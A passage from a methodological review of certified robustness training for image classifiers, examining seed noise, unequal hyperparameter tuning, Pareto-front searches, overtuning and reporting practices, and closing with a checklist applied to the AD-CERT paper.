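| AD-CERT over CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.32 | Same | Doubtful |
| Kaulen's MTL-IBP over Mao's | TinyImageNet 1/255 | 2.94 | Kaulen and colleagues, single figures | Clear |
| Kaulen's SABR over Mao's | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.83 | Same | Doubtful |
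| Mao's IBP over Shi's | CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2.47 | Different verifiers | Undecidable |
| CROWN-IBP over IBP, 3,200 epochs | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1.50 | No repeats, and IBP had an extra adversarial loss | Undecidable |
| L-infinity distance network over improved IBP | CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.13 | One figure against the best of five, with no deviation for the distance network | Undecidable |

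## Tuning every method equally before comparing

Running more seeds gives a more precise average for one configuration (a complete choice of settings), but it can't show whether a better configuration exists. In Mao and colleagues' three-seed runs on TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP reached 21.69% certified accuracy and SABR reached 21.14%. This 0.55-point gap exceeds the 0.46 points that a single planned comparison needs on this test. Kaulen and colleagues later searched for better settings for both methods. CROWN-IBP's best result rose to 22.20% and SABR's to 28.86%, putting SABR 6.7 points ahead. A stronger verifier can't explain SABR's gain, because attacks on Mao and colleagues' main SABR network had already shown that no verifier could certify it on more than 21.16% of the images.

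The measured gap between two methods A and B is

(best_A − best_B) + (shortfall_B − shortfall_A) + seed noise,

where "best" is a method's average certified accuracy with the best possible settings, and "shortfall" is how far the tested configuration falls below it. Extra seeds shrink only the noise. Suppose the inventors of A tune it for months and copy B's settings from an old paper. B then has the larger shortfall, and with enough seeds the difference in tuning will look like a statistically significant difference between methods.

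### Six methods retuned in shared code

In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues ran every method with the same code, network, initialization, learning rate and verifier, and with the same schedule on each test. For each method they tuned the L1 penalty, the weight of the clean loss and the method's own settings, aiming for the highest certified accuracy.

The main results beat the published certified accuracy in 26 of the 30 combinations of method and test. The largest drop was 0.79 points, for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Averaged over the five tests, IBP gained 1.3 points and CROWN-IBP 1.6, while the four newer methods gained 0.2 to 0.6. The published results for the older baselines had been further below what those methods can achieve, so the best method's lead over IBP shrank on every test.

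| Test | Best method's lead over IBP, published (points) | After retuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

In the published results for MNIST at 0.3, IBP left 6.90% of the images uncertified and the best methods left 6.38%. Mao's group expresses this gap in relative terms, with IBP's certified error 8.15% higher. After retuning, the errors were 6.20% and 6.05%, a relative difference of 2.48%. With three-seed averages, the relative difference falls to 1.3%.

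Better settings account for most of IBP's improvement on this test. Running the published settings in the new code raised certified accuracy by 0.08 points, and tuning added another 0.62. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more than half of IBP's gain probably comes from the stronger verifier. Mao and colleagues think the effects of code and tuning can't be fully separated, because their corrections to batch normalization also made new settings usable.

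Their tuning was more equal than in earlier work, but it still depended on what earlier papers had chosen. For the SABR box ratio, they usually kept the published value but raised it in steps of 0.1 when many images were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so they could never find a smaller ratio. They settled on 0.4 for TinyImageNet, whereas the values chosen in the later search were 0.001 to 0.002. Other settings changed too, so the ratio may not explain all of SABR's improvement there. Still, a search that starts from a poor published value and moves in only one direction can easily miss much better settings.

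### Searching for whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues also questioned reporting only one configuration per method. Most methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single result partly reflects which of the two its authors preferred. The study instead compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A network belongs to a method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

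Their search uses Bayesian optimization. It begins with ten random configurations and fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then trains the configuration expected to extend the front most, updates the model and repeats.

It measures the extent of a front by its hypervolume, which for two measures is an area. Suppose the front contains one network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and another with 70% and 64%. Together they cover an area of 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.508. A network with 75% and 62% would add 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. A network with 78% and 58% would add nothing, because the first network beats it on both measures.

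Kaulen's group ran three searches of 100 trials each for every method and test. The searches covered 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP, including the warm-up, ramp, learning rate, regularization and loss weights. Fast verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search. A thorough verifier then checked the networks on the resulting front, skipping near-duplicates.

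The table compares some of the results with earlier ones. Each pair gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Method | Earlier result | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 (Mao and colleagues) | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 (original paper) | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 (Mao and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54 |
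| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 (Mao and colleagues) | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 (Mao and colleagues) | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 (Mao and colleagues) | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 (Mao and colleagues) | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Kaulen's group picked these configurations from each front because they compared well with the earlier result, which makes the search look slightly better than it is. CROWN-IBP's gains of 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 points in certified accuracy also aren't due to tuning alone, since Mao's group used loss fusion and Kaulen's did not.

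The next table gives the two ends of each front, again as clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
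| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
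| TinyImageNet 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies of the four methods are within one point of each other. All four contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy matters more, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the methods are broadly comparable at this radius and that progress there has stalled. Results on MNIST at 0.3 were similarly close, with IBP reaching 94.00%, slightly more than any configuration they list for the newer methods.

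At the smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined fronts. Equal tuning did not shrink every gap. On TinyImageNet, the best method's lead over IBP grew from 8.2 points in the original publications to 8.9 after the search. The newer methods had been undertuned there as well.

### How the two studies differ

| | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in the main comparison | Six | Four |
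| Search | Small grids, narrowed by hand | Automated, 300 trials per method and test |
| Goal | Highest certified accuracy | Front of clean and certified accuracy |
| Ramp, learning rate and optimizer | Fixed | Searched |
| Batch size on CIFAR-10 | 128 | 512 |
| Epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 240 | 260 |
| Restarts of the training attack | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 | With loss fusion | Without loss fusion |
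| Thorough verifier | MN-BaB | α,β-CROWN |

Both groups allowed 1,000 seconds of verification per image on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but a faster processor does more work in that time. Kaulen's group used H100 cards, while Mao's used much slower 2080 Ti and L4 cards. For Mao's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 3.3% of the images remained undecided, so more computation could have raised certified accuracy by a few tenths of a point or more.

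These differences make it risky to compare SABR from one study with MTL-IBP from the other. Within each study, the two methods share most conditions. Comparing the same method across the studies gives only a rough estimate of its shortfall, because the code and hardware changed along with the settings.

### How a search selects lucky runs

Neither group trained every candidate with several seeds, so both searches favoured lucky runs. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect with a simple model.

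Suppose a search has found N promising configurations. Their true averages vary with standard deviation τ, and the seed adds noise with standard deviation σ. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's score exceeds the average score of the group by about

m_N · √(σ² + τ²),

where m_N is the expected excess of the best of N runs, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten runs). Only a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of this lead is real. With ten configurations and both deviations at 0.35 points, the winner leads by 0.76 points on average, but half of that is luck. Retraining it with new seeds would lower its result by about 0.38 points.

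Averaging several seeds per configuration reduces the effect of luck but leaves fewer configurations to try. The same formula gives these results for 30 training runs.

| Use of 30 runs | Real improvement (points) | Luck in the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 configurations, one seed each | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 configurations, three seeds each | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Trying more configurations finds a slightly better one, but its score in the search is far too high. If the true differences are half as large (τ = 0.175), the order reverses narrowly (0.16 against 0.18 points of real improvement). It therefore makes sense to search with one seed per configuration and run repeated seeds only on the few best. The winner's search score should never be the reported result.

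Fronts have the same problem, since a run can get onto the front through lucky clean accuracy or lucky certified accuracy. The bias is also larger for a method that had 300 trials than for one run with a single configuration copied from a paper, because even if both had perfect settings, the first would have had 300 chances to be lucky.

### Tuning on the test images

A method can score well by chance because of the training run or the images used to evaluate it. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the same images they use for the final result. Mao's group did this, and Kaulen's group did the same in its main experiments for comparability, although it called the practice clearly problematic.

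To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images set aside for validation. They tuned on those images, then evaluated the networks on the test images. The fronts tuned on validation images were worse than those tuned on test images everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods generalize.

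However, the networks in this experiment probably also had less training data. The description of the experiment mentions no retraining on the full training set. The experiment used RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* library, whose usage example with a validation split loads the saved network from the chosen trial and evaluates it on the test images without retraining. The paper's script may differ from this example, but if it did the same, the networks learned from 40,000 images instead of 50,000. With batches of 512, they also received 79 updates per epoch instead of 98. Both changes could lower accuracy, regardless of whether the tuning used test images.

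The disagreements between networks described earlier give a rough estimate of how much tuning on the test set alone could inflate scores. At 2/255, two networks from different methods disagree on about 1,500 test images, so the choice of test images adds noise of about 0.27 points to each network's score. Picking the best of ten equally good networks would then inflate its score by about 0.4 points, and picking the best of 300 would inflate it by about 0.8. The real effect should be smaller, because networks trained with the same method probably disagree less and most of the 300 are not close to the best. If the fronts moved by much more than this, the smaller training set is the more likely cause.

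Three results would separate the two effects:

1. the network tuned on validation images and trained on 40,000 images
2. the same settings retrained on all 50,000 images
3. settings tuned on the test images, also trained on all 50,000

The difference between 1 and 2 measures the effect of the missing training data, and the difference between 2 and 3 measures the effect of tuning on the test images. Each result needs several seeds, since the expected differences are about as large as the seed noise.

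### When more searching makes the choice worse

A separate validation set keeps the final score honest, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. After many trials, a search may replace a good configuration with a worse one that happens to score higher on the validation images. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it as

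overtuning = (true error of the current choice) − (lowest true error among all choices so far),

where a "choice" is any configuration that had the best validation score at some point in the search. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first configuration that any of these choices achieved.

For example, suppose the successive choices have validation accuracies of 60%, 62% and 63%, but true accuracies of 60%, 62% and 61.5%. The search ends with the third configuration, although the second was half a point better. The largest improvement over the first configuration was two points, so relative overtuning is 0.5/2 = 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration tried.

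Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published search results from several large studies, leaving out searches that hardly improved on the first configuration. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in others it affected more than half the searches.

In a closer analysis of one study, with 500 trials per search, overtuning became more likely as the search went on, but the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Bayesian optimization led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the resulting loss was about a quarter smaller.

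These rates shouldn't be carried over to certified training, since much of the evidence comes from small tabular datasets. A validation set of 10,000 images and Bayesian optimization should keep the losses small. But certified training searches use a single split and select on accuracy, and in Schneider's analysis, selecting on accuracy led to larger losses than selecting on log loss. Repeated cross-validation would help but multiply the training time.

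Other remedies have mixed results. Drawing a new split for every trial helped in some settings but was slightly harmful overall. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only a little. Reserving another set of images for the final choice can make results worse because it leaves less data for the search. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls overtuning an open problem and says the risk depends on the number of trials, the search strategy, the type of setting and the amount of data.

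### A procedure for a limited budget

The full protocol of Kaulen and colleagues took about 1,550 GPU-hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 237 for the search and the rest for verification. Most of that compute can be saved while still tuning every method equally.

1. Fix the code, network, data augmentation, initialization, treatment of batch normalization, batch size, total epochs, optimizer and verifier for all methods. Lambda-zero can stay at 0.5 and the warm-up at a few epochs, unless the comparison is about them.
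2. Set aside 10,000 training images for validation, and leave the test images alone until the settings are final.
3. Search the settings that control the strength of the IBP loss: kappa for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the final beta for CROWN-IBP, the box ratio for SABR and alpha for MTL-IBP. Add the training radius, L1 penalty, learning rate and ramp length for every method, and the attack radius for SABR and MTL-IBP. Use wide ranges, spaced logarithmically for alpha, the box ratio, the L1 penalty and the learning rate. If the best value lies at the end of a range, extend the range.
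4. Give each method the same number of trials with one seed per trial, and count the trials made while developing a new method.
5. Shortlist about five configurations per method and rank them with a thorough verifier on the validation images.
6. Retrain the winner on all the training images with at least five new seeds. Verify these networks on the test images and report all the results.

Reducing the number of trials per search is a poor way to save compute. Increasing it from 20 to 50 still enlarged the area under Kaulen's fronts by 1.6% to 16%. The gains from the next 50 trials were smaller, but they differed between methods.

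| Method | Growth in area from trial 50 to 100, CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 4.0% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| SABR | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Stopping every search at 50 trials would therefore slightly favour IBP. A single search can also get stuck among mediocre settings. ADA-research's *Hyperparameter Optimisation using CTRAIN*, a worked example for the library, recommends repeating the search with several seeds when the results are meant for a paper. Three searches of 50 trials are a reasonable minimum.

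Verification is a better place to save time. The 100-second limit mentioned earlier is enough for ranking on CIFAR-10, while TinyImageNet needs about 250 seconds. At 100 seconds per image, verifying one MTL-IBP network for 2/255 takes about 21 hours. The usual 1,000-second limit is worth using only for a final figure that will be compared with published ones. Verifying fewer images also saves time but adds noise. With 2,000 images, the measured difference between two networks that disagree on 15% of them has a standard deviation of almost 0.9 percentage points.

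The fast verifiers are a better substitute for the thorough one in step 5 at radius 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, their rankings of the networks on each of Kaulen's fronts were close to the thorough verifier's, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 1. At 2/255, the correlations were between 0.33 and 0.85. Fast verifiers are even less suitable for comparing different methods at that radius. With CROWN-IBP bounds, Mao's CROWN-IBP network came first of the six and the MTL-IBP network came last. With MN-BaB, the MTL-IBP network came first and the CROWN-IBP network came fifth.

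The following table gives the estimated H100 hours needed to run the procedure for MTL-IBP. The estimates assume that Kaulen's search times cover all 300 trials, which gives 47 minutes per trial at 2/255 and 68 minutes at 8/255.

| Step | CIFAR-10 2/255 (hours) | CIFAR-10 8/255 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 search trials | 118 | 170 |
| Thorough verification of five shortlisted networks | 104 | Not needed |
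| Training the winner with five new seeds | 4 | 6 |
| Verifying those five networks | 104 | Up to 163 |
| Total | 330 | Up to 339 |

The 2/255 column uses the 100-second limit. The last verification figure for 8/255 is an upper limit because it comes from runs that allowed 1,000 seconds per image. With five seeds, we can detect a gap of about one point at 2/255. Detecting a half-point gap would require 13 seeds and increase the final verification time from 104 hours to about 270.

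Researchers who only have enough compute to tune their own method can start from published work for the baseline. ADA-research's *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* contains 145 trained networks from Kaulen's final fronts. Each is a single run selected on the test images, so its score is probably a little too high. Retraining the baseline from its published settings with five new seeds removes the part of this bias that comes from a lucky run, and takes about four hours of training for MTL-IBP at 2/255, plus verification. The settings are still tuned to the test images, which gives the baseline a small advantage. When proposing a new method, an error that favors the baseline is safer than one that favors the new method.

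## Checking what a published paper discloses

A reader can retrain a baseline from its published settings only if the paper gives all of them. To judge a published gap between methods, the reader also needs to know how many training runs were done and how much their results varied. Papers on certified training differ widely in how much of this they report.

### Runs and spreads in eight papers

The table covers eight papers on bound-based training whose results appear in the comparisons above. The sample is not random, and it probably makes disclosure in the field look better than it is, because several of these papers were written to examine seeds or tuning.

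| Paper | Runs per result | Spread | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2018) | One | None for the main results | Single run |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | One in the main results | Medians over networks of different sizes | Single run |
| Shi and colleagues (2021) | Five on CNN-7, three on the other networks, apparently one on TinyImageNet | Standard deviations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Best run |
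| Jovanović and colleagues (2021) | One, plus ten in a separate test of plain IBP | Every run listed in that test | Run with the tuning seed |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | One, plus three in an appendix | Standard deviations for all 30 combinations of method and test | Run with the tuning seed |
| Kaulen and colleagues (2026) | One, plus three in an appendix | Error bars in a figure, and the largest deviation in the text | Single run picked by a search |
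| De Palma (2026) | Up to six | 95% intervals | Apparently the first run |
| Melis and colleagues (2026) | One, plus three on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Standard deviations for that test only | Single run |

Six of the eight papers report the spread over seeds for at least one test. But in all eight, the headline figure, which later papers copy, seems to be from a single run or the best of several. Shi and colleagues report averages in their tables but only the best of five runs in their abstract. Mao's group and Kaulen's group both compare their results with the best run.

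Mao and colleagues write that the published results they compare with are the best of three seeds. This can't be right for every paper, since the IBP figure is the best of five, and Shi's group wrote that the main earlier results had no repeats. If specialists disagree about how many runs lie behind a number, the original papers did not report it clearly enough. Mao's group also points out that, as a consequence, retraining with a published configuration rarely reproduces the published number, even in the original code.

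### Settings, baselines and tuning

Five of the papers allow a closer comparison of the other disclosures.

| Paper | Varied alone | Baselines | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Kappa | Retrained IBP, on an older schedule | Procedure not disclosed |
| Shi and colleagues | Ramp length, lambda-zero, each regularizer | Retrained on the same schedule; long runs quoted | Procedure not disclosed |
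| Mao and colleagues | L1 penalty for IBP; box ratio and alpha at 2/255 | All six methods retrained; earlier results quoted beside them | Published grids, on the test images |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Alpha for MTL-IBP | All four methods retrained; earlier results quoted beside them | Published search space, 300 trials per method and test, on the test images |
| Melis and colleagues | Alpha on TinyImageNet; the teacher at 8/255 | Quoted in the main table; CC-Dist retrained on three tests, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP (CC-Dist without its teacher) at 8/255 only | By hand, number of trials not stated |

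None of the five papers varies the total number of epochs while holding the ramp fixed, so a reader can't tell from them whether a method needs 160 epochs or 260.

The "not disclosed" entries come from Kaulen and colleagues, who write that most papers in the field don't disclose their tuning objective or procedure, and name the SABR and TAPS papers as examples. The MTL-IBP paper is an exception and reports that De Palma's group tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Mao's group tuned for certified accuracy alone, and this difference affects how its improvement looks.

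| MTL-IBP result | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255, original paper | 80.11 | 63.24 | 143.35 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 143.23 |
| TinyImageNet, original paper | 37.56 | 26.09 | 63.65 |
| TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues | 35.97 | 27.73 | 63.70 |

Retuning raised certified accuracy by 1.2 and 1.6 points but barely improved results on the original objective. The two groups had chosen different points on nearly the same trade-off, which readers can tell only because both groups stated what they were optimizing.

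Some choices appear only in the code. Mao and colleagues found that when earlier programs split a large batch into smaller ones to save memory, batch normalization used the statistics of each small batch, so the split changed the training. They remark that most researchers would never find such faults, because they would have to read each implementation closely. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Shi's group takes the batch normalization statistics from unperturbed images, while De Palma's group takes them from attacked images for the IBP bounds and from both unperturbed and attacked images at test time. Nobody has established whether this choice matters, so a paper should state its choice, or at least publish the code, as Shi, Mao, Kaulen, Melis and their colleagues do.

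### Errors in quoted figures

Quoting published results avoids retraining, but copied numbers can contain errors. For SABR on MNIST at 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 92.98%, while Mao and colleagues quote 93.40% from the same paper. Both quote the same clean accuracy. The lower figure matches the CROWN-IBP result in Kaulen's table, so it is probably a copying error. It understates SABR's certified accuracy by 0.42 points, more than three times the pooled seed deviation on that test.

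A paper can also credit a figure to the wrong source. Mao's group credits CROWN-IBP's 53.97% at 2/255 to Xu and colleagues, who introduced loss fusion, but the number comes from Zhang and colleagues, who computed one bound per class. The benchmark's apparent gain of 3.14 points for CROWN-IBP therefore comes from comparing two versions of the method, as well as two sets of settings.

On TinyImageNet, both later groups quote a certified accuracy of 17.87% for IBP. The abstract by Shi and colleagues gives a verified error of 82.36%, or 17.64% certified accuracy. The higher figure may come from another version of the paper or another experiment, but neither group says so.

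### Le and Cao's survey of 11 papers

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that improve certified accuracy and found that none reports confidence intervals. For each paper, they recorded the largest improvement in any experiment. All 11 were smaller than the largest seed deviations in Le and Cao's own experiments, and they conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

Only three of the 11 papers concern the kind of training compared here.

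| Kind of method | Papers | Largest improvements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound-based training | 3 | 6.5, 7.26, 9.85 |
| Networks with limited sensitivity by design | 6 | 2.04, 2.7, 3.95, 4.64, 8, 8.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2 | 4.4, 5 |

The bound-based papers are those that introduced CROWN-IBP, SABR and COLT, a method that combines convex bounds with adversarial training. The second group covers Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. It includes two papers on L-infinity distance networks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Seed noise in these eight papers may be quite different from seed noise in IBP training.

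The survey's criterion is also narrow, because it counts only confidence intervals and not the medians over many networks in the CROWN-IBP paper. The survey leaves out papers that do report seed variation, including two from 2021, by Shi and colleagues and by Jovanović and colleagues. Le and Cao give no rule for choosing the 11 papers. Their finding supports the complaint that many papers omit confidence intervals, but it doesn't show that the whole field does.

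The comparison with seed noise is weaker still, because it uses the deviations of ordinarily trained networks. Le and Cao also chose the largest deviation for each dataset. For most radii on the Mars images, the deviation was about 6 points, which exceeds only six of the 11 improvements. For bound-based training, the right comparison is with the deviations measured on certified networks, and all three improvements in the table are many times larger than those deviations.

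### Why papers report so few repeats

Verification time is the main obstacle to repeating runs. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify the SABR networks on a single front, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues list computing times that explain where they repeated their runs.

| Test | Training, one run (hours) | Verification, one run (hours) | Three runs in total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
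| MNIST 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 11 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.8 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 7.4 | 72.5 | 240 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 43 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 24.9 | 42.8 | 203 |

The paper uses three seeds at 8/255, which takes the least computing time of the three harder tests. Computing time does not explain the lack of repeat runs on MNIST at 0.1, where three runs would take 11 hours.

Custom also helps explain why papers leave out the spread of their results. Mao and colleagues observe that papers often quote earlier results to save computation, even when the verifier and its time budget differ. When the baseline is a single quoted number, reporting a spread for the new method seems to add little, and a paper that omits it doesn't stand out.

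A third defence is that a certificate belongs to one particular network, so researchers may as well publish their best one. Le and Cao reply that this turns the seed into another tuned setting. Someone deploying a network can still reasonably pick the best of ten. But recommending a training method in a paper implies a claim about what other people will get when they use it, and a single chosen network is poor evidence for that.

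Authors can reduce verification time by setting a shorter time limit. With the shorter limit described earlier, verifying those SABR networks took 227 hours instead of 1,585. At 8/255, where fast verifiers are a good substitute, authors can also use them for the repeats and keep the thorough verifier for one network.

Verifying every repeat on the same 2,000 test images would cut verification time by about 80% but would overstate the deviation. If the coin-toss estimate for disputed images holds, a deviation of 0.42 points on all 10,000 images at 2/255 would appear as about 0.7 points on 2,000. Authors who use a subset should report its size.

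Kaulen and colleagues go further and propose that the field develop networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Repeated runs would then take little more time than the training itself.

### A checklist, applied to AD-CERT

A reader or reviewer can get most of the way with seven questions.

1. How many runs lie behind each headline figure, and is it an average, a single run or the best?
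2. Which tests have a spread over seeds, and from how many runs?
3. Did the authors retrain the baselines, and do the retrained baselines reach their published results?
4. Did every method get the same verifier, time limit and hardware?
5. Which images guided the tuning, and how many configurations did each method get?
6. Does the paper give the full schedule and all loss weights, and does it vary any of them alone?
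7. Does the lead exceed the noise, and does it hold against the best-tuned baseline known?

The AD-CERT paper by Melis and colleagues is a good test case because it is recent, discloses a lot and claims small improvements on all five standard tests.

Each headline figure comes from a single run. At 8/255, the paper also reports results for four teachers, which gave certified accuracies of 35.21%, 35.60%, 35.61% and 35.84%, and the main table shows the highest. The 35.60% that appears elsewhere in the paper comes from a different teacher than the 35.84%, so seed noise alone does not explain the gap between them.

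Over three seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78 ± 0.15%, CC-Dist 34.68 ± 0.32% and MTL-IBP 35.05 ± 0.90%. AD-CERT's average is close to its headline figure, which is reassuring. But three runs can't establish the paper's claim that AD-CERT reduces seed variance. Even the sixfold difference between its standard deviation and MTL-IBP's has a p-value of about 0.05, and Mao's group measured a standard deviation of only 0.18 points for MTL-IBP on the same test.

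**Baselines.** The baseline results in the main table are copied from earlier papers. A second table compares AD-CERT with a version of CC-Dist retrained in the same code and with AD-CERT's settings. The largest lead claimed in the abstract, up to 5.40 percentage points in certified accuracy, comes from this second table.

| Test | CC-Dist, published | CC-Dist, retrained | AD-CERT, same table | Lead over retrained | Lead over published |
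|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 64.60 | 59.80 | 65.20 | 5.40 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 35.52 | 34.55 | 35.60 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 27.88 | 23.57 | 27.68 | 4.11 | −0.20 |

Most of the 5.40-point lead exists because the retrained CC-Dist baseline scored below its published result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. They suspect the teacher is the cause, since alpha and the L1 penalty match the original. Whatever the cause, the lead does not measure the advantage over CC-Dist at its best.

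**Verification.** AD-CERT's figures come from α,β-CROWN, while the benchmark figures beside them come from MN-BaB on other hardware. The paper reports AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 as both 65.08% and 65.20%, with identical clean accuracy. These are probably two verification runs on the same network. If so, verification alone changed the result by 0.12 points, a quarter of the claimed 0.48-point lead.

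**Tuning.** The authors adjusted alpha by hand, guided partly by certified accuracy on the evaluation images, and do not say how many configurations they tried. On TinyImageNet, they also reduced the weight of the clean loss from 0.3 to 0.1. Before that change, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 27.68%, slightly below the published results of both CC-Dist and MTL-IBP. Afterwards it was 28.19%, above both.

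The paper discloses its settings well. It lists the schedule, batch size, learning-rate cuts, regularization and final loss weights for every test, and it shows results for eight values of alpha on TinyImageNet. It takes the ramp and the number of epochs from Mao's benchmark without varying them, so its results don't show whether they suit AD-CERT.

AD-CERT's leads in the main table are within the noise, as the earlier tests found. Its three-seed average at 8/255 is better evidence. It exceeds De Palma's six-run average for CC-Dist by 0.73 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.012 with the pooled standard deviation. That would be enough for one planned comparison, but it narrowly misses the 0.01 threshold needed for a claim about five tests. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues certifies 30.67%, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. AD-CERT may well be a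 real improvement at 8/255, but it no longer has the highest certified accuracy on every test.
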